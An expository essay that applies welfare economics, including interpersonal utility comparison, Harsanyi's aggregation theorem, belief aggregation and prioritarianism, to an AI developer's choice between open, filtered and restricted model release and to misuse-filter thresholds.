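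If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, which brings back Arrow's problem. Greaves and Lederman argue that the theory faces serious problems even if someone finds a good way to do this. Suppose a patient prefers filtered release to restricted access for himself, but most people who imagine living his life prefer restricted access. If the combined ranking follows the majority, it contradicts his preference about his own life, which conflicts with the preference account of welfare. If it includes only comparisons that everyone accepts, it leaves a huge number of lives unranked. The remaining option is to make what is better for one person depend on a complex set of preferences, with nothing more basic to explain why, and they find this deeply unattractive.

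The method is also prone to bias. An employee of an AI company probably knows many programmers and few long-term hospital patients, so she will imagine the programmers' frustrations more vividly.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, offers a partial remedy. He points out that people already compare different versions of themselves, as when they remember becoming happier after leaving a job, or save money because they expect to need it more later. Perhaps each person can accurately judge only lives close to her own. Even then, many people's judgements could form a chain from the programmer to the patient, as long as they were consistent with each other. A programmer who had been in a hospital during a cyberattack would be a useful link. But small errors could add up along a long chain.

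### Similar brains and similar behaviour

Another possible basis for comparison is physical similarity. If two patients have the same injury, similar brains and similar reactions, the simplest assumption is that they suffer about equally. Greaves and Lederman note that a hedonist could use similar brain states to compare people, whereas separate sets of preferences have no obvious connection to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, argues that comparisons are harder to justify for pleasure than for satisfied preferences or objective goods, because people experience pleasure only from their own point of view.

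A brain scan can show similar activity in two people's brains, but researchers have to assume that it feels the same to both people. Hardly anyone would doubt this assumption for severe pain. It helps less with a filter, because the developer has to compare one person's irritation with another's fear, which are different feelings even within a single brain.

People who get to know each other well increasingly agree about which of them has the stronger preference, so they seem to be comparing utilities. Narens and Luce (1983) argue that this inference is probably mistaken. A couple might agree that one of them cares more about where they live and the other more about holidays simply because that division has prevented arguments.

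Large groups are easier to compare than individuals in one respect. Some people may feel everything more intensely than others, but if they are as common among patients as among users, the differences will largely cancel out in the averages. The developer could then assume that an average patient and an average user would suffer equally from the same event, and focus on how much the events differ. That assumption would be wrong if illness made people more sensitive.

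### Money and years of life as common measures

If everyone values the same good, analysts could use it as a common unit. Money is the obvious candidate, but Greaves and Lederman point out that the compensation test implicitly compares people's welfare by treating an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone.

Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2012), in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously*, propose using life as the unit instead. They start from a dispute over a mid-1990s report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose cost-benefit analysis valued a death at $1.5 million in wealthy countries, $300,000 in middle-income countries and $100,000 in poor ones. Critics called this fundamentally unfair. Courard-Hauri and Lauer assume that all lives are equally valuable and conclude that such differences must come from the value of money. By the report's figures, a dollar would then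 be worth 15 times as much to someone in a poor country as to someone in a wealthy one.

The same method could express a nuisance as an equivalent risk of death. Suppose a user would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, and a poorer patient would pay $50. If each would also pay $30 to avoid a certain nuisance, the nuisance is as bad as a 3 in a million risk of dying for the user and a 6 in a million risk for the patient. An analyst who assumes that a given risk of death is equally bad for both would therefore give the patient's $30 twice as much weight as the user's.

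That assumption may be wrong. Courard-Hauri and Lauer cite a study that found no evidence that attitudes to death depended on social class, race or ethnicity. But two people can fear death equally even if one has more to lose. Richer people may pay more for safety partly because their lives go better, in which case the method will underestimate how much a dollar is worth to them. People also fear some causes of death more than others, so researchers would have to ask rich and poor about the same risk. Valuing lives equally is a good moral principle for a public body, but it isn't a measurement of anyone's welfare.

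Analysts could instead use a longer list of goods, such as health, income, education and freedom. A patient who does worse than a user on every item is very probably worse off. If he does better on some and worse on others, someone has to decide how much weight to give each item. Pivato, drawing on Arrow, doubts that the same weights could suit two people with very different goals. Choosing the weights also raises much the same questions as comparing the two people's utility directly.

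### Giving everyone the same scale

Normalisation puts different people's utilities on a common scale. The scores from 0 to 1 in the running example come from range normalisation, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that range normalisation is the only way to compare different people's preferences. Since he also thought it unfair, he concluded that welfare can't consist in satisfying preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes both that it is the only way and that unfair comparisons would justify rejecting the preference-satisfaction account of welfare.

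Range normalisation can seem unfair because it gives the difference between each person's best and worst options the same weight, however much is at stake. Suppose restricted access would leave a user with a slightly worse holiday planner, while open release would expose a patient to a serious risk of death. The rule gives the holiday planner and the patient's life equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with expensive tastes. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, the rule treats them as equally well off when each gets their favourite.

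Part of the problem is that the scale covers only the three available options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this the narrow version of a rule. The broad version covers all the decisions that might come up, so the holiday planner would take up a tiny part of the user's scale and the risk of death a large part of the patient's. The broad version is harder to use because the developer would need to know roughly where each release option falls among everything that might happen to each person.

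The paper prefers the broad version anyway, partly because narrow rules can lead to circular choices. If only two options are available, range normalisation gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so adding up the scores is the same as holding a majority vote. In the running example, those votes are circular, as before, so the narrow rule's choices are too.

Sen had another objection, which was that other rules look just as fair. For example, we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. A third rule, which the same paper favours, gives everyone's utilities the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. The users' utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of

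(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6²) ÷ 3 = 0.187.

The square root of this variance is 0.432. Dividing each of their utilities by 0.432 gives 2.31, 1.85 and 0, which have a variance of 1. Rescaling the other groups' utilities in the same way gives the totals in the last row below.

| Rule | Open release | Filtered release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Equal sum | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
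| Equal variance | 3.29 | 4.24 | 4.10 |

Restricted access wins under Sen's alternative, although the groups' preferences are the same in every row. This happens because the rule gives more weight to people who score their middle option low. A person with utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 gets a scale about 1.7 times as large as that of a person with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. The two patterns are mirror images and neither suggests a stronger preference, which is a good reason to reject the rule.

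The case for equal variance over equal range depends on how people score the options between their best and worst. Suppose one person finds five of ten options perfect and five terrible, and scores them 1 and 0. A second person scores one option 1, one option 0 and the other eight 0.5. With equal ranges, the first person has far more influence over most choices, because she sees a large difference between many pairs of options, while the second is indifferent among eight of them. Equal variance partly corrects this by making the second person's scale about 2.2 times as large relative to the first's.

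The paper is guided by what it calls the principle of equal say, and tentatively concludes that equal variance satisfies it best. But equal say is a different aim from equal concern for welfare. Equal variance is a sensible choice if the developer wants a compromise that gives each party the same influence. If it wants to know which release does the most good, though, it should not assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. Narrow variance normalisation would still give the holiday planner's interests about as much weight as the patient's life.

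### Why people would exaggerate

Range normalisation also rewards people for exaggerating. Suppose people exposed to attacks actually value restricted access at 0.9. If they say so, restricted access beats filtered release by 1.9 to 1.8. If they instead score it 0, as though it were as bad as open release, its total falls to 1.0 and filtered release, their favourite, wins.

Other groups could do the same, and the scores would then show little more than which options people were trying to help or block. Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, showed that in large elections with several candidates, strategic voters overstate the strength of their preferences when they can express it. Different voting rules can then have the same possible outcomes, so allowing more detailed scores may achieve nothing.

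Equal variance discourages this slightly. When the exposed group scores restricted access at 0 instead of 0.9, the variance of its reported utilities goes up, so the rule shrinks its scale and its support for filtered release falls from 2.22 to 2.12. The lie still works, because filtered release wins with 3.97, whereas restricted access would have won with 4.43 if the group had answered honestly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states the general result that people can sometimes gain by lying under any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and doesn't make one person a dictator.

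A developer could replace people's scores of the options with evidence that is harder to fake, such as hospital records or the number of customers who leave. The developer would learn more about what happens to people, but would still have to decide how much a cancelled operation matters compared with a lost customer's inconvenience.

### The exchange rate in a misuse filter

Developers make these comparisons even if they never write them down. Suppose many people send a model the same request, and a share p of them would use the answer to cause harm. Each of these people would do harm H, and each of the others would gain a benefit B. For every person who sends the request, answering it does pH of harm on average and (1 − p)B of good. The filter should therefore block the request when

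pH > (1 − p)B.

This is the same as requiring the exchange rate H ÷ B to be greater than (1 − p) ÷ p. The table gives that threshold for different values of p.

| Share of requesters who would cause harm | Block if H is more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 × B |
| 10% | 9 × B |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 × B |
| 1 in 1 million | 999,999 × B |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave, takes a similar approach. It asks the model to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because the model's replies work more like policies than individual choices. It says some tasks might be so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks would be fine even if most users requesting them had bad intentions, because the possible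 harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

If a model follows the formula and refuses when one requester in a million is harmful, then H, the harm from a harmful requester, must be at least about a million times B, the benefit to each honest one. If preventing a death is worth $12 million, the harm from a requester who would kill one person outweighs a benefit of about $12 to each of the others. If each harmful requester had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 deaths, and refusing would be justified even if each honest requester lost up to about $120,000.

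The constitution refers to people who "could" cause harm, and many of them never would. H therefore has to be an average over everyone who could misuse the answer, including those who don't. It should also count only the harm that the answer adds, so it will be small if the same instructions are easy to find online. B is likewise only what an honest user loses when the request is refused. When the filter on Fable 5 flagged a request, an older model answered instead. Honest users lose less under that arrangement, which strengthens the case for blocking unless the older model's answer is nearly as useful to an attacker.

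The formula doesn't capture everything in the document. Anthropic also asks the model to consider whether it would cause the harm directly, whether the person at risk consented, and how vulnerable the people involved are. A few prohibitions, including one on helping to create biological weapons, apply whatever the instructions, so they don't depend on a case-by-case exchange rate. Anthropic also counts legal and reputational harm to itself, so a refusal may partly reflect the company's own interests. An outsider who inferred H ÷ B from such a refusal would overestimate how much weight Anthropic gives to victims.

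Calculating the implied exchange rates can still reveal inconsistencies. Suppose a developer blocks a chemistry request when 1 in 1,000 requesters is harmful, but answers a cybersecurity request when 1 in 100 is. Suppose also that honest requesters benefit equally from both answers. The first decision implies that a harmful chemistry requester does at least 999 times as much harm as an honest one gains, and the second implies that a harmful cybersecurity requester does at most 99 times as much. Both decisions can be right only if the harmful chemistry requester does at least ten times as much harm as the harmful cybersecurity requester. If the developer's experts think the two are about equally dangerous, the developer should change at least one of the decisions.

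## Adding up utilities and Harsanyi's theorem

The exchange-rate formula for misuse filters adds up gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. A developer could combine them in other ways, for instance by counting large losses more heavily. Bentham told his readers to add but gave no argument for adding in particular, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill did not clearly say that he was adding, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

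John Harsanyi made two arguments in the 1950s, both based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice between gambles. According to *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018), he sketched the first in a few lines in 1953 and added the second in 1955, and economists took time to see how much the two papers had changed their field.

### An equal chance of being anyone

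The first argument imagines an observer who must choose a policy without knowing who she is. She has an equal chance of being each member of society, and she will have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi held that her preferences would be moral ones, because she has no reason to favour anybody. In Greaves's version there are three further premises:

- The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms for choice under risk.
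- Each person's own ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- If the observer knows for certain which person she will be, she ranks gambles as that person does.

Someone who satisfies the axioms values a gamble at its average utility. In the running example, the observer has a one-in-three chance of belonging to each group, so she averages the three groups' utilities. If the number of people is fixed, averaging and adding rank the options in the same order.

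The third premise determines how the observer ranks gambles within one person's life, but not how she compares a patient's gain with a user's. She has to judge that herself, by choosing between gambles over different people's lives. Her preferences between such gambles are the extended preferences described in the previous section, and they may differ from another observer's.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would follow maximin instead. But maximin would require them to give up any benefit, however large and likely, to avoid a slight loss in the worst position, and hardly anyone treats their own risks that way.

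However, people may treat risks to themselves differently from inequality among others. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) used a questionnaire to compare how people rank risky payoffs with how they rank distributions of income among other people. The rankings differed systematically, whatever the respondents' cultural background. Harsanyi was describing how an impartial person should choose, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that many people would have to change their minds to accept his argument.

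### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument needs no imaginary observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of options, including gambles, satisfies the axioms.
- Society's ranking satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.

He proved that society's utility, W, must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

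W = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ.

These premises alone would allow a person's utility to have a negative weight, so that social welfare rose when that person did worse. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, noted that ruling this out takes one more premise. If society prefers an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive.

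Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) explain in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that Harsanyi considers only preferences that fit expected utility and drops the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### A proof for two people

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people with very little mathematics. The proof works as follows for a user and a patient.

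We scale each person's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and write (a, s) for an outcome that gives the user utility a and the patient utility s. We set society's utility to 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), then compare two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | (a, s) | (0, 0) |
| Second gamble | (a, 0) | (0, s) |

In both gambles the user has a half chance of a and the patient has a half chance of s. Neither of them minds which gamble society takes, so society must be indifferent as well:

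½ × W(a, s) + ½ × W(0, 0) = ½ × W(a, 0) + ½ × W(0, s).

Since W(0, 0) is 0, it follows that W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s).

The next step is to find W(a, 0). By the definition of her scale, the user is indifferent between getting a for certain and a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. The patient gets 0 either way, so society is indifferent too. If w stands for society's utility when the user gets 1 and the patient 0, then W(a, 0) = w × a. In the same way W(0, s) = v × s, where v is society's utility when the patient gets 1 and the user 0. Therefore

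W(a, s) = w × a + v × s.

For example, if w is 0.3 and v is 0.7, an outcome that gives the user 0.8 and the patient 0.5 is worth 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59 to society.

The argument depends mostly on the coin toss. In the first gamble the two people win or lose together, and in the second exactly one of them wins. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, but that preference would violate the premises because each person's own prospects are the same in both gambles.

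### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't determine w and v, so it doesn't determine how much of a user's convenience is worth a given gain in a patient's safety. In the running example, each of the three options ranks first under some set of weights, so a developer could accept every premise and still choose any of the three.

The weights need not match the size of the groups either. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out that the usual averaging of utilities across a population goes beyond what Harsanyi proved, since under his theorem a tenth of the people could have half the weight. Harsanyi acknowledged in a footnote that his premises leave the relative weights open. He added that further premises could settle them only to the extent that comparisons of utility between people had a basis independent of anyone's value judgements.

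The premises require society to use the same weights in every decision. Suppose a developer approves one policy that lowers users' utility by 3 units and raises patients' by 1, and another that lowers patients' utility by 2 units and raises users' by 2. The first decision makes sense only if a unit of utility counts at least three times as much for patients as for users, and the second only if it counts no more for patients than for users. If the effects add up, the two policies together leave each group 1 unit worse off than if the developer had approved neither.

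*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to a powerful AI system that serves everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) According to the post, the system could make a choice that everyone opposes unless it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. One commenter reasonably asked how likely such a choice would be and how bad it would be, since a rule with a rare flaw may still be better than the alternatives.

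An outsider could not work out a utilitarian society's weights from its choices, because doubling the patient's utilities and halving the patient's weight would predict exactly the same choices. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that this problem arises only with the plain sum. Under maximin, for instance, society switches from helping patients to helping users when it considers the two equally well off, so an outsider can infer from its choices how it compares them, but not whether the comparison is right.

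### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. The utilities in his theorem come from choices between gambles. They rank a person's outcomes in the same order as her welfare does, but the gaps in utility between outcomes may not match the gaps in welfare.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. A person would then be indifferent between 25 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, because √25 is half of √100. Now suppose one policy gives one person 100 units of welfare and another person 0, while a second policy gives each of them 36.

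| | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 12 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum favours the second policy, whereas a utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose the first.

Sen held that he could judge gaps in welfare by introspection and did not have to use gambles. Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the premises will choose policies by adding up these utilities anyway. He saw no benefit in refusing to call them welfare, and described the refusal as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

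Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" had no definite scale, just as a cube "twice as big" could have twice the width, surface area or volume. In her view, Harsanyi chose one permissible meaning of "well-being" and showed that, with that meaning, the good is a weighted sum, so the dispute with Sen is only about words.

A hedonist might instead measure happiness by counting the distinguishable steps between two levels of it, or by measuring whatever in the brain produces it. Greaves replies that there is no reason to expect such measures to track how much a change matters, whereas the scale derived from gambles reflects how important each change is to the person's life.

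Her argument is persuasive against the charge that Harsanyi made a mistake, but it doesn't help someone who adds up a different quantity. HM Treasury adds up points of life satisfaction, which it gets from surveys and not from people's preferences between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support that sum unless a point of satisfaction corresponds to a fixed amount of the utility measured from those preferences, and nobody has shown that it does.

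### Fair chances

Suppose a developer has one place left in its restricted-access programme, and two equally exposed hospitals apply. Giving the place to either hospital seems equally good. Tossing a coin seems better than just picking one, because it gives each hospital's patients a fair chance. But if society's preferences satisfy the axioms, the coin toss can be no better than either outcome.

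Diamond (1967) raises this objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. He rejects the second premise, in particular the independence axiom as applied to society. A person choosing for herself may have no reason to prefer a coin toss between two equally good things over either one, but society has to consider how it treats different people.

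One reply is that exactly one hospital gets the place either way, so the toss changes nothing that matters. A society that values the toss also seems to have a reason to toss again after the coin lands, since it would again be choosing between a certain winner and a fair chance. Diamond's supporters can answer that the losing hospital has already had its chance. But if having had a chance matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a toss and being passed over without one are then different outcomes, and society can prefer the first without violating the axioms. Describing outcomes this way defends the axioms against the objection, but it also makes them easier to satisfy and therefore less informative.

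Fair chances can also matter for a more practical reason. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines two parties who want the universe for incompatible purposes and would each have a 30% chance of winning if they fought. An AI system that leaves neither worse off must give each at least a 30% chance, so it has to prefer an even lottery to handing everything to either side. The axioms forbid that preference. Another commenter suggested tossing a coin first and then building a system with the weights it selects. That would work, but the fairness would come from the parties' agreement, not from the system's own preferences.

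A society can also keep a weaker form of the independence axiom. Mononen requires the axiom only where there are no trade-offs between people, and assumes that a mix of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. Society then considers a range of weights and judges each option by the weights that give it the lowest score. Suppose the two hospitals' weights sum to 1, each weight can be anywhere from one third to two thirds, and the place is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either hospital scores one third, but a coin toss scores one half, because each hospital expects one half whatever the weights. The same rule favours people who are doing badly, and maximin is its most extreme form.

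### When people agree for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probability to each event. People disagree about the probabilities of events involving AI, as Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Fable 5 suggests.

Suppose a developer proposes to release a model, and nobody knows whether it will help defenders or attackers more. Group 1 is companies whose software the model could repair. Group 2 is firms that are paid to clean up after break-ins. The table gives each group's gains and losses on a common scale.

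| | Defenders benefit most | Attackers benefit most | What the group expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +2 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Group 2 | −3 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | |

Group 1 is 90% sure that defenders will benefit most, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Group 2 is 90% sure of the opposite and also expects 1.5. Both groups approve of the release, so by the Pareto principle society should too, even though the total utility will be −1 whichever group is right.

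The two groups can both approve only because they disagree about the facts. If they used the same probability that defenders would benefit most, group 1 would approve only if that probability was above 60%, and group 2 only if it was below 40%.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If society gave group 1 three times the weight of group 2 and trusted group 1's forecast, it would approve this release. But under the same weights, a release with group 1's gains and losses a third as large would again appeal to both groups and have a weighted total of −1 in either state. If the range of possible policies is wide enough, such a case exists for any two positive weights, so society can avoid the conflict only by giving one group no weight.

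Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. It applies to groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. If such a group accepts any belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, its beliefs must always be those of a single member.

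Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995, which he explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). When people's beliefs and values differ enough, a society that satisfies the axioms and follows every unanimous strict preference must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If it must also side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, no rule can meet all these conditions, because society would be indifferent to a loss that affected only a group with no weight.

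According to Mongin, most writers on the subject would give up the Pareto principle before the axioms. His own, more direct reason for giving it up is that a shared preference should not count when people hold it for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some expect it to end the country's old way of life, which they dislike. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact while adding a little convenience. An official who cites their agreement as a reason to build has to ignore that some of them will be dismayed whatever happens.

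Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, compare such agreements to a duel in which each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. They argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't claim that society should stop it. Their argument seems the right answer to anyone who defends the release on the grounds that people may take risks with their own welfare. Consent may be a reason not to interfere with a bet between two people, but a developer that releases a model is choosing for everyone.

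Gilboa and colleagues require society to share people's indifference between two options only when those people agree on all the relevant probabilities. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities. In the example, society need not approve the release just because both groups do, and it rejects the release if it gives their utilities equal weight.

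### Combining people's forecasts

A drawback of averaging probabilities is that society's forecast depends on whether it takes the average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one group thinks there is a 90% chance that defenders will benefit most, and another says 50%, so the average is 70%. Then a trial produces a result that is twice as likely if defenders benefit most. Updating the average gives 82%, but averaging the groups' updated probabilities gives 81%.

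*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can avoid this by adding up utilities but combining probabilities by multiplication. In the example, the two groups' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The square root of 9 × 1 is 3, so society's odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. After the trial, society's odds double to 6 to 1, or 86%, and society gets the same answer if each group updates first. Dietrich proves that, under some mild conditions, no other kind of rule lets a group both maximise expected utility and learn from evidence in the standard way.

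Neither method is safe if people have private information. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. An official then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew white will say odd, because the other person probably drew black, and anyone who drew black will say even, because the total is probably zero. If both say odd, the official should realise that both drew white, so the number is two and both answers are wrong.

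Once the two people hear each other's answers, they will realize this and change their minds. Two security teams could make the same mistake if each found one rare sign of an attack and assumed the other had found nothing. A developer that collects only their probabilities would miss this, so it should ask what each team has seen.

The LessWrong post's author suggested in the comments that an advanced AI system could use its own, better probabilities and work out what people would want if they knew those probabilities. This would end the false agreement in the example, because the two groups would not agree under any single probability. Today, though, the company that wants to sell a model is often the best-informed forecaster of its effects.

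## Weight for the worse off and limits on adding small losses

A utilitarian sum with equal weights counts a gain of one unit the same whoever receives it. Many people think the gain matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and most discussion of it goes back to work by Derek Parfit in the 1990s.

A prioritarian also adds up welfare, but first applies a function to each person's welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. *A Better Calculus for Regulators* (Adler, 2017) compares an outcome that gives three people 3, 10 and 15 units of welfare with one that gives them 7, 7 and 13. The first has the larger total, 28 against 27. But the square roots add up to 8.77 for the first and 8.90 for the second, so a prioritarian who uses square roots prefers the second.

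The distributional weights in government guidance only convert money into welfare, and prioritarianism applies after that step. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of welfare. A utilitarian then values doubling a cleaner's income and doubling an executive's income equally, while a prioritarian gives more weight to the cleaner's gain. People can also be badly off without being poor. If a gift would add equally to the welfare of two people on the same income, one healthy and one in constant pain, a prioritarian would give it to the one in pain.

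### From the sum to maximin

The square root gives fairly mild priority. Adler describes a family of functions in which a number, γ, sets the strength:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

where w is a person's welfare. When γ is 1, the logarithm takes the formula's place. A γ of 0 would give the utilitarian sum, 0.5 gives the square root (doubled, which changes no ranking) and 2 gives −1 ÷ w. As γ rises, the rule comes closer to maximin.

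One way to choose γ is to imagine moving a little welfare from someone at 9 to someone at 3, with some of it lost in the transfer. With the square root, the transfer is worth making if less than about 42% is lost. With a γ of 2, it is worth making even if 88% is lost.

This choice can determine whether a release goes ahead. The table uses the running example, with baselines of 5 for users, 2 for people exposed to attacks and 8 for vetted organisations, and multiplies the vetted organisations' gains by 3.

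| | Open release | Filtered release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 6 | 5.8 | 5 |
| People exposed to attacks | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Vetted organisations | 9.2 | 8 | 11 |
| Sum | 17.2 | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.90 | 6.97 | 7.20 |
| Sum of −1 ÷ w | −0.78 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| Lowest welfare | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |

Restricted access wins under the first two rules because the vetted organisations gain so much from it. Filtered release wins under the rule with γ = 2 and under maximin because it is slightly better for the people who have least.

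A prioritarian also has to say what counts as zero welfare. Adding 10 to all nine figures does not change the utilitarian or maximin rankings, but with a γ of 2 restricted access now ranks first, because everyone seems fairly well off and the gaps between them matter less. Adler puts zero at a year lived on $1,000, based roughly on the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, but someone else could defend a different figure.

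### The case for and against maximin

A developer that follows maximin, the rule Rawls favoured, can justify its choice to the worst-off person, because every other option would have left someone at least as badly off. No gain to better-off people can override that person's complaint.

But the worst-off person's complaint may be tiny. In the table, maximin would select filtered release even if restricted access raised the vetted organisations' welfare to a million, because restricted access lowers exposed people's welfare by 0.3. Maximin also gives no guidance if the worst-off person has an incurable illness and fares the same under every option. A common refinement then compares the next worst off, but a tiny loss to one person can still outweigh any gain to people who are better off.

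*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers a less extreme rule, which judges a society by the welfare of the person at a chosen position in the distribution, such as a tenth of the way up. Maximin is the limiting case. The rule keeps the single worst-off person from determining the whole evaluation, but a policy could make everyone below the chosen position much worse off without lowering its score.

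*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes a rule that follows maximin until the worst-off person reaches a set level of welfare, then switches to the utilitarian sum. A developer using it would bring exposed patients up to that level before considering anyone's convenience. The paper also covers the reverse rule, which is utilitarian when everyone is badly off and gives more priority to the worst off as conditions improve. This fits the way triage guidelines change in a crisis. The two rules recommend opposite responses to an attack that leaves a whole city badly off, so their supporters need to explain why priority for the worst off should grow or shrink in an emergency.

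### When a prioritarian overrules everyone

The main argument for prioritarianism is that moving a unit of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one seems an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions or affect anyone else. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle. Adler argues that five other plausible conditions, including impartiality and the Pareto principle, leave only the utilitarian sum and the prioritarian rules as serious candidates. The Pigou-Dalton principle then rules out the sum, because such transfers don't change it.

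Risk makes the choice harder. In one of Adler's examples, a policy has an equal chance of giving Able 90 units and Baker 10, or the reverse, so each expects 50. The alternative gives each of them slightly less than 50 for certain. The Pareto principle, applied to people's prospects, favours the first policy because both expect more under it. A prioritarian chooses the second because it spares one of them from ending up with 10. If she ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's units, she would choose it even if it gave each of them only 41.

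The most serious objection to prioritarianism is that it can lower two people's prospects in order to give priority to one of them. Harsanyi's theorem shows that this conflict between priority and people's prospects is general, because a society that satisfies the axioms for choice under risk and respects everyone's prospects has to add up utilities.

Adler replies that prospects reflect ignorance. In another of his examples, Jim and June can each have 3 units for certain. The alternative is a gamble with three equally likely results: Jim gets 15 and June 1, June gets 15 and Jim 1, or both get 1. Each expects about 5.7 from the gamble, but at least one of them is certain to get 1 instead of 3, and there is a one-in-three chance that both will. Adler sees no reason why an official who knows this must choose the gamble. His reply is persuasive when an official imposes the risk, but less so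 if Jim and June both understand the odds and ask for the gamble.

A prioritarian could avoid the conflict by taking the square root of each person's expected welfare instead. Able and Baker would then get their gamble, since √50 + √50 is 14.1, which is more than the 13.4 from giving each of them 45. But whichever of them wins, the square roots of their actual welfare add up to only 12.6, so anyone following the rule would knowingly choose a result that it ranks below giving each of them 45. Adler rejects the rule for this reason and calls the choice between the utilitarian sum and the ordinary prioritarian rule "a genuinely hard choice".

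### What the rules imply for rich and poor

Adler compared these rules with cost-benefit analysis in a model based on American data. Its population has five ages, from 20 to 60, and five incomes, from about $15,000 to $123,000. The policy lowers everyone's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Moderate priority means a γ of 1, and strong priority means a γ of 2.

The first two columns of figures show the value of protecting a 40-year-old under each method, on a scale where protecting a 60-year-old on the lowest income is 1. The last two show the highest acceptable cost, averaged over the whole population.

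| Method | 40-year-old, lowest income | 40-year-old, highest income | Highest cost if all pay equally | Highest cost if the richest group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook cost-benefit analysis | 1.8 | 31.0 | $91 | $91 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1.8 | 3.9 | $48 | $184 |
| Moderate priority | 2.3 | 2.6 | $59 | $360 |
| Strong priority | 2.9 | 1.8 | $78 | $804 |

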